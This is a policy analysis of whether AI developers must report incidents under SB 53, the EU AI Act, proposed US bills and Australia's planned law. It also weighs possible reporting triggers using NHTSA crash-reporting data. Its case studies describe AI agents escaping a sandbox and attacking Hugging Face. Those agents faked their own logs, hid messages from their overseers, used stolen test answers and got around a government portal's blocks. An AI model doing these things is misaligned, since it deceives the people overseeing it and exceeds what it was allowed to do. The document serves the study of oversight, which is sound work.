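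If both incidents had been reportable and all three laws had been in force, the deadlines would have mattered more in the Medicare case than in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, so its reports would have been due by 23 July in New York and Illinois and by 4 August in California. It told the public on 21 July, before either deadline. Its security team had documented the Medicare access by 12 August, so those reports would have been due by 15 August in New York and Illinois and by 27 August in California. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, two weeks after the later deadline.

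The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. If, before anyone was hurt, a developer discovered that one of its agents had accessed a hospital's ventilator controls, the rule, read literally, might not require the developer to notify anyone.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The three laws define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. It is any of the following:

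1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

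A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

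In the earlier example of an agent that shuts down a hospital's computers for two days, the death of one patient would make the incident reportable under the third category if the developer had lost control of the model. The laws do not define loss of control. If no patient died or was injured, the shutdown would not be reportable under that category. The theft of a model's weights would also not be reportable under the first category if nobody was hurt.

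The first three categories all require harm, and a government will usually hear about deaths without a report from an AI company. A report could still be useful, because a hospital may not know that an AI agent caused its shutdown.

### Testing the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face didn't kill or injure anyone, so only the fourth category could apply. In July, soon after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that category's elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each one uncertain.

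The first requirement was that the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. They had evaded their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. They may instead have been using every available means to complete a task without hiding anything, and Arnold and Llerena noted that public reports did not settle the question.

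More evidence came out in August. The outside investigation found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An agent that falsifies its logs misleads whoever reads them, and the statute specifically mentions monitoring, so this element now looks much easier to satisfy than it did in July.

The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception itself. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to see whether agents would deceive the company or attack a real business, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's narrower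 reading is closer to the text.

The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that the attack did limited financial damage and fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the definition. They add that autonomous hacking ability makes an agent's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI.

A reasonable argument on the other side is that the definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. The element also concerns what an incident shows about future risk, so the limited damage doesn't decide the matter. Hundreds of agents had jointly broken into a company's production systems, which is some evidence that a later attack could be far worse. But the statute gives no baseline for judging whether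 the risk has "materially increased", so a developer could conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report.

Arnold and Llerena object to this design more generally because a developer has to report only if it has already determined whether a model deceived it and how dangerous the model is. Officials need the report to find out those same two things.

The fourth category also leaves out agents that deceive or defeat only outsiders. In the Medicare case, the agent got around the Australian agency's blocks. In another case, Anthropic's models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation. Nothing in the public accounts of either case suggests that a model deceived its developer.

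### What California's officials and the law's author said

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". The public did not yet know about the falsified logs, because OpenAI's technical report and the outside researchers' report did not come out until 16 days later. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

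At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state's only sure way to find out would be to look inside the companies. (California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, alleging inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.)

SB 53 only partly provides for updates to its reporting rule, although Governor Gavin Newsom's spokesperson responded to criticism by saying that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not have to do so for "critical safety incident", so the legislature would have to change that definition on its own initiative. New York and Illinois will require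 their agencies to recommend any needed updates to the law as a whole.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong, that he had worked hard to produce a bill the governor would sign, and that the work was not finished. By September he was emphasizing what California had lost when Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack because it gave the state several ways to act. He was running for Congress at the time and had made AI safety one of his campaign themes. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have since called for California to strengthen SB 53.

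### Why the threshold is so high

The high threshold was partly a concession to the bill's opponents. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". One limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. Others cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while several business and technology groups opposed it or demanded amendments.

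The threshold can also be defended on its merits. The California Legislature said in its findings that it wanted to alert officials and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. The Governor of California (2025) said when signing the bill that it balanced protecting communities with letting the industry grow. If reports are rare and serious, a small state office can read each one properly, as all three laws require. Europe's data protection authorities receive hundreds of breach notices a day, and AI companies run so many tests that a loose definition could produce a similar number of reports. Anthropic alone searched more than 141,000 runs to find its first three intrusions.

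Critics answer that the reports are too short to be very burdensome. Arnold and Llerena argue that such a light duty can cover a wider range of events, and that lawmakers should save narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the victims and the AI companies themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

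The critics have the better of this argument, at least for break-ins. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no AI breakout had clearly met the bar in the state laws. A rule that required a report whenever an agent entered an outside organisation's systems without permission would have produced perhaps a dozen or two from the incidents known so far. A legal duty would presumably have brought more to light, but the office could have received many times that number and still read them all. The concern about a flood is stronger for near misses, which are harder to define and probably far more common. (A later section considers which events a better rule should cover.)

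### The White House accord

In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits, and mention no promise to report incidents. An audit might uncover an incident that a company had kept quiet, but this would help the victim only if someone then informed them.

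### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which was law as of early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, had the clearest answer to the gap in the state laws. Three of its four triggers required no harm at all:

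- unauthorised access to a model's weights
- a model's deception of its own developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit it
- loss of control of a model

A developer would have had 72 hours to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The duty would have applied to every company that trained a model above the state laws' computing threshold, whatever its revenue.

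If an agent's escape from a sandbox counts as loss of control, the Hugging Face attack would have been reportable under this version of the bill without anyone needing to argue that it posed a catastrophic risk. OpenAI might also have owed an earlier report, since its agents had taken over the company's internal software store by 5 July. That report could have reached the government before the agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July. Much would have depended on how regulators defined loss of control and whether anyone in government acted on the report within three days.

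The introduced bill required little more detail than the state laws do. A report had to give the date, explain why the incident qualified and state whether it involved internal use. Any further contents were left to later regulations. The bill gave officials no power to demand documents. It would also have displaced state rules on incident reporting, so a court ruling against the federal duty could have left developers with no duty to report incidents.

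Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the revised bill and the other two proposals would all leave stronger state laws in place. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The other two proposals would also give the government ways to learn about a dangerous model before an incident. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A rule tied to release alone would not have covered the internal prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

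The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator at OpenAI in late June might have seen the alert about the agents' message board without waiting for the company to decide it was reportable. That would depend on the evaluators' access and whether they could keep up with the volume of tests. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028.

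## What do the EU AI Act and Australia's planned law require?

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those developers. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Australia announced a similar reporting duty after the Medicare access incident but has not yet passed the law.

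### Two duties in one Act

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. These companies must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies, according to the text quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 55 does not require these companies to tell the affected third party.

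Article 73 imposes a separate duty on companies that supply AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. The supplier must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days. A deployer that discovers the incident must immediately inform the supplier.

The EU had planned to apply Article 73 from August 2026. The National Law Review reported that in July the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, Article 73 does not require a European company to report serious harm caused by its high-risk agent, although the GDPR or NIS2 may apply. If the developer of the agent's underlying model learns of the harm, it may have to report it under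 Article 55.

### What makes an incident serious

Both duties depend on the definition in Article 3(49) of the Act. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both "serious and irreversible"
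- a breach of duties in EU law that are "intended to protect fundamental rights"
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is in some ways broader than the American definition of a critical safety incident. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died as a result, the developer would have to report the death whether or not it had lost control of the model. But if the hospital recovered after two days and no patient was seriously harmed, the incident might not qualify, because the disruption was not irreversible. Near misses do not count, and neither does a model deceiving its own developer, which can be reportable in California even if it causes no harm.

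DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the Act for leaving many of these terms vague or undefined. The European Commission has published draft guidance on Article 73 with definitions and practical examples. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft assumes one AI system, one event and one cause. In one of their examples, pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination. No single algorithm malfunctioned, so it is unclear which supplier would have to report. In another, attackers split a hacking campaign into small tasks that looked innocent when Claude received them one at a time.

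The criticism is fair, though it matters less for the incidents of 2026. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI ran all of them, so nobody had to work out which company should report it. The problem will be harder when agents from several companies contribute to the same accident. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also point out that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no set way to report.

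### Deadlines and contents

The Act does not say how many days count as "undue delay", but the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines in days. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The deadlines run from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

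| What the AI led to | First report under the Code | Report under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | No separate category |
| A person's death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days (2 for a "widespread infringement") |

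A developer that follows the Code must update its report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. If the Hugging Face attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July, five days after it linked the attack to its agents. An update would have been due by 22 August, four days before the company published its technical report.

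The Commission has also published a reporting template for these developers. According to act legal, the first report must cover:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- which model was involved, and the evidence of its involvement
- what the developer has done or intends to do
- what the developer recommends that the authorities do

Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. They also describe related patterns from the developer's monitoring, which can include data on near misses. A developer that doesn't yet know something can say so and fill it in later. These reports contain far more than the four sentences that could satisfy California, and outsiders had to wait until late August to learn much of this information about Hugging Face. The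 developer must keep its documentation for at least five years.

The Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Code contains the same assurance. act legal compares this to the GDPR, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

The Code doesn't require developers to report near misses individually. However, they must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). The AI Office might therefore learn about a near miss eventually, but possibly months later and in a longer document about something else.

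These commitments apply only to companies that signed the Code. OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta publicly refused to sign in July of that year. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it never promised to meet the Code's deadlines.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta disagree, arguing that the attack falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident because it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. They add that Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding.

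Whether the intrusion qualifies as a serious incident under the Act depends mainly on the provisions about property and fundamental rights. OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took private code and credentials. That could be serious harm to property if "property" includes data and control over one's own computers, which the Act leaves unclear. EU law recognises the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so an intrusion that exposed Europeans' personal data might qualify if it also involved a GDPR violation.

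This would produce odd results. A developer whose agent broke into a European government server might have to report the break-in if the agent found patient records, but probably not if it found only unpublished statistics. Yet the break-in would show just as much in either case about what the agent can do and how poorly its developer contained it.

Supporters of a broader reading can argue that the Code's drafters would hardly have set a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches if they thought such breaches never met the Act's definition. Sceptics can reply that the deadline applies only to breaches that do meet it, and that a voluntary code cannot expand a statute. The category of cybersecurity breaches is also ambiguous. Its first example, the theft of model weights, is an attack on the developer, and it isn't clear that "cyberattacks" includes attacks by the developer's own model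 on somebody else.

The sceptics have a slightly stronger case on the text, because the definition lists the outcomes it covers and a break-in is not one of them. The EU's courts would make the final decision, but they have not yet considered the question. Until they do, a cautious company would report a serious break-in, though a company that did not would have a respectable legal argument.

OpenAI seems to have notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack but not of two other incidents, according to Euractiv's September article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents had used a German-language website as a message board. In the other, according to independent security researchers, they had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless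 tasks and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. Ten days before Euractiv's article, Hennis had written that OpenAI did report the website incident. Euractiv's account is probably more reliable, at least on RubyGems, because a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about it.

Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly. The Commission cannot easily correct such an interpretation if it never hears about the incidents, and outside researchers revealed the RubyGems case.

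### Whether the Act covers tests

Even a very serious incident may fall outside the Act if it happens during a test, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test of models, including an unreleased prototype.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, he thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape from a test meant the company had put it into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a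 virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack also affected customers in the EU.

The comparison is a good argument about what the law should cover. A model in a closed test environment ordinarily affects nobody else, which is a good reason to exempt it, but that reason no longer applies when the model attacks a stranger's server. The comparison is weaker as a reading of the existing text, because the exemption depends on whether the company has put the model on the market. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

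People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission could make this argument without proving that either company broke the reporting rule, because developers also have a duty to assess and reduce the risks of their models. It would still have to overcome the exemption.

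If Scannell is right, the reporting duty does not cover most of the known incidents of 2026, because they happened in training or testing. GovAI objects that even when the duty applies, the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident or any routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The AI Office could receive a perfect report about a badly sealed test environment and would not have to warn anyone else who used a similar one.

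### Enforcement so far

The AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered, among other topics, whether models ran in environments they could not break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

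On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had reportedly found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient and asked for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in late November, four months after OpenAI's announcement, the office was still asking how many incidents there had been, as well as where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices.

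Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. As of early December, the Commission had not publicly concluded that either company had broken the law.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, whereas New York's limit is $3 million for a repeat violation. The Commission can also fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers to a request for information, and it can restrict a model's sale in the EU. OpenAI may argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from July because its enforcement powers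 had not yet begun.

Large fines do little if the regulator can't discover violations. The independent experts who advise the AI Office have warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report. Uuk describes an open letter in which the Future Society and other groups complained that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

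### Australia's plan

Australia began work on a reporting duty on the day its Prime Minister disclosed the Medicare access. On 24 September, the Prime Minister's department (PM&C) published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review of the government's response and of the law. The reviewers were to recommend which AI incidents companies should report, at what threshold and through which channels. They also had to consider how AI firms should cooperate during an incident and whether existing offences and penalties were strong enough to deter incidents.

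On 10 November, Albanese announced that AI companies would face mandatory safeguards, including a duty to report AI security breaches and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that a new AI safety regulator would implement them. The government has accepted 18 recommendations and plans six duties for AI companies, including "rapid" notification of incidents. It also proposes some protection for those who report, and expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

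The phrase "AI security breaches" suggests a more useful trigger than the EU's, at least for break-ins. An agent that gets round a government portal's access controls has breached its security, even if it reads only statistics and harms nobody, but this would probably not be a serious incident under the EU's definition. But the phrase doesn't obviously cover the false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, since the model didn't need to break into anything to send it.

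Australia has not yet decided how many hours "rapid" means or when the time limit starts. If it started at discovery, even a 72-hour limit could have allowed OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal to arrive eight weeks after the access. Parliament will also have to decide whether deployers must report as well as developers, and what penalty a company faces for failing to report.

The law's reach abroad may be the hardest part to get right. OpenAI is an American company, and the agent that entered the portal was an internal model that Australians could not buy or use. A law that applied only to AI products on sale in Australia could fail to cover the incident that prompted it.

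## Which events should have to be reported?

Australia's planned law will have to specify which events companies must report. A law could require a report when an agent does harm, when it enters someone else's system without permission, when a safeguard fails, or when a company learns something that would change outsiders' estimate of the risk.

### Four possible triggers

The American state laws and the EU AI Act rely mostly on harm to decide which incidents must be reported. Harm covers the events that people care about most, and a company can't easily deny that a patient has died. It can still deny that its agent was the cause, especially if hospital staff or other software also made mistakes. The bigger weakness is that reporting starts only after someone has been harmed. A developer whose agents had broken into ten companies' systems without damaging anything would not have to report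 anything until a later break-in caused harm.

Unauthorised access is usually easier to establish, because a break-in leaves records on at least one side. This trigger would have covered the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare access and Anthropic's intrusions, whatever the agents took. It misses harm an agent does with access it already has. For example, the hair salon's records disappeared because an agent misused permissions the software firm had given it. Companies could also argue about the word "unauthorised", since agents routinely read public web pages and some sites' terms forbid automated visitors. A rule could avoid most of that argument by listing specific acts, such as exploiting a software flaw, getting round a block, or using a password that nobody issued to the agent.

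A safeguard can fail without any outsider noticing. A duty to report such failures would have applied when OpenAI's agents took over the company's software store, before they entered Hugging Face. But a company with few safeguards would have few failures to report. In Anthropic's case, the models had a path to the internet because two companies misunderstood each other, so a lawyer could argue that there was no safeguard to fail. The federal guidance on "control incidents" avoids this problem by focusing on what the agent did.

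Arnold and Llerena prefer a trigger based on information. Companies would report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and evidence of poor security. This could cover a discovery made in a sealed test, before any incident. But it is the easiest trigger to escape, because the company has to predict what would surprise outsiders and can always say that everyone expected the finding. Materiality in securities law works similarly, and companies have made few filings under it. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the categories and drop some once people understand them well. That would help, but companies would then follow the agency's list more than the general test.

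Vague reporting requirements have failed before. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers responded when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, was unclear about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. Some denied that the defects existed or were related to safety, and one later recalled its cars over the same fault. Wei and Heim also cite a 2023 study by Kesari of state breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

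The table applies the four triggers to events described earlier, and to a variant of the salon case.

| Event | Serious harm | Unauthorised access | Safeguard failure | Changes estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over its software store | No | No, the store was OpenAI's own | Yes | Yes |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the Medicare portal | No | Yes | Arguable | Probably |
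| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Probably not | No | Arguable | Arguable |
| Agent deletes the salon's records | Only if small losses count | No | No, none existed | Probably not |
| Database refuses to delete the salon's records | No | No | No, the safeguard worked | No |

Unauthorised access gives the clearest answers, but it misses the takeover of the software store, which was the best early warning of the summer.

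### The case for near misses

None of the triggers covers the near miss in the last row of the table. The software firm could learn from the refused command that its agent confuses businesses with similar names, before any salon loses its records. The TWA crew near Dulles in 1974 received no such warning.

Near misses are also far more common than accidents. Wei and Heim, whose study RAND republished in 2026, cite research on hospital incident reports in which 82 per cent of incidents did no harm, 18 per cent did minor or temporary harm, and less than 1 per cent did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

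The gap between these figures is a reason not to use either to predict the number of AI incidents. Both depend heavily on what staff count as a near miss and whether they report it. But a regulator that hears only about disasters caused by agents will probably have very few cases to learn from, and in each one someone will already have been harmed.

Wei and Heim also found that most near-miss schemes are voluntary, and that researchers agree nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary sharing, while GovAI wants near-miss reporting to be mandatory. The best argument against GovAI's position is that it might produce more reports than a regulator can handle. American road-safety rules provide some evidence of how many that is.

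### How carmakers report crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report certain crashes. The current rule is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It covers automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

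A company has five calendar days to report a crash that:

- kills anyone or sends anyone to hospital
- strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- sets off an air bag
- leaves a vehicle needing a tow, if an automated driving system was in use

Companies must report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems by the 15th of the following month. These are crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage, and less damaging ones in which the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

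The order's deadline runs from when a company receives "notice" of a crash, and an unverified complaint or a newspaper story counts as notice. The company doesn't have to decide whether its system was at fault or whether the crash shows a wider danger. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted a broad, objective definition of a crash so that companies would make fewer subjective judgements. Under an equivalent rule for agents, reporting would depend on whether an agent had entered an outside system, and the regulator would assess catastrophic risk.

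NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies had been required to report the most serious crashes within one day, so they needed staff on call at weekends, even though the agency often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA extended the deadline to five days, added the damage threshold for minor crashes, and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information. It also dropped the monthly report that companies had to file even when they had no crashes.

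NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes serious gaps in the data. Some manufacturers receive data from a car almost immediately after a crash, while others learn of it only if the owner calls, so a company with better monitoring may appear to have more crashes. The agency doesn't collect mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. Some companies have confused the two types of system, and some crashes appear more than once. Companies can also ask the agency to withhold the narrative as a business secret.

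NHTSA replies that the order is an early-warning system and was never meant for comparing companies. It says the reports on Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to the agency's safety work. In May 2026 the agency declined requests to add near misses, mileage and outside verification, partly because of the extra work, and said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation.

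### How many reports would a regulator get?

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Marcus (2026), citing the same article in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, writes that most of them are not known to have caused real-world harm. Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, reasonably asks about the others. But if a regulator received a separate report for each incident, it might miss the few that mattered.

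The burden would depend on how long each report takes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that the crash order will produce 9,574 reports a year, including updates, and that a company will spend about two hours on each. The agency expects to screen three-quarters of them in 15 minutes each and the rest in two hours each. That comes to 6,582 hours a year, which is less than the work of four full-time staff.

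A rough calculation for AI needs several assumptions:

- Ten large developers have to report.
- Reports on agents take four times as long as crash reports, so a company spends eight hours on each and the regulator spends 2.75 hours screening it.
- A full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year.
- Serious harm happens ten times a year, which is a guess.
- About 20 cases of unauthorised access are known, and a legal duty would bring ten times as many to light.
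- Each developer files 30 reports a year of information that changes the estimate of risk. This is also a guess, and a company that read the duty narrowly might file none.

There is a little evidence on safeguard failures. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its agents' internal coding runs over five months, and about 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts, or about 2,400 a year. Many came from deliberate tests, so this estimate assumes that half were real failures and that every developer has as many as OpenAI. The last row of the table assumes 30,000 flagged events a year, to match the Axios report.

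| Trigger | Reports a year | Company hours | Screening hours | Full-time screeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 10 | 80 | 28 | Under 0.1 |
| Unauthorised access | 200 | 1,600 | 550 | 0.3 |
| Information that changes the estimate of risk | 300 | 2,400 | 825 | 0.5 |
| Safeguard failure | 12,000 | 96,000 | 33,000 | 18 |
| Every flagged event | 30,000 | 240,000 | 82,500 | 46 |

Even if the results for harm and access were ten times too low, a small office could handle the work. A duty to report every safeguard failure would require a much larger office just to screen the reports, and some reports would also need investigation. If one report in a hundred led to a 200-hour investigation, 12,000 reports would require another 13 full-time investigators. A national government could afford this, but it would have trouble hiring so many people who can read an agent's logs, and they would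 spend most of their time on events that turned out to be harmless.

Software could do some of the screening. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses language models to classify public incident reports because human review is becoming impractical (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). A regulator that did the same might rely on models made by the companies it supervises.

The totals also depend on what counts as one event. If each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had needed its own report, that attack alone would have produced more than three times the table's annual figure for unauthorised access. Related actions should go into a single report that gives the number of agents, much as related intrusions count as one incident under the SEC's rule.

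### Tests and internal use

Some proposals would require reports only about released products. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), for example, describes a mandatory "post-deployment" regime. Such a regime would have left out most of the known incidents of 2026, which happened during training or testing. Arnold and Llerena expect this gap to grow, because developers are often the first to use their most capable models and may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

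Misbehaviour during a test should have to be reported only if the agent reaches a system outside the developer's control. Safety teams deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to report every success might provoke less of it. The crash order has a similar limit. It covers prototypes as well as cars on sale, but only on publicly accessible roads, so a crash on a private test track doesn't count. The rule for agents should likewise apply whether or not the model is on sale.

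The comparison doesn't settle whether the incident involving OpenAI's software store should be reportable, since the store was on the company's own network, the equivalent of a private track. But OpenAI used that network for much besides the test, and agents had taken control of part of it against the company's wishes. An exemption for tests should therefore cover only what happens inside the test environment, even if the developer also owns the systems outside it.

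### Who should report when several companies are involved

The crash order applies to both the maker of an automated system and the company that operates the vehicle. Each must report the crash or make sure the other has, and the second company files only if it has materially different information. NHTSA had learned little from duplicate reports, which had sometimes caused confusion.

This would work for agents too. The company running the agent (the operator) should normally report, because it knows the task and the permissions it gave. The developer should also report if it holds evidence that the operator lacks, such as the model's chain of thought. An outside tester counts as an operator. In the Anthropic, Meta and Gemini cases, a tester would have had to tell the developer what it had seen and check that one of them reported it, even if their contract required secrecy.

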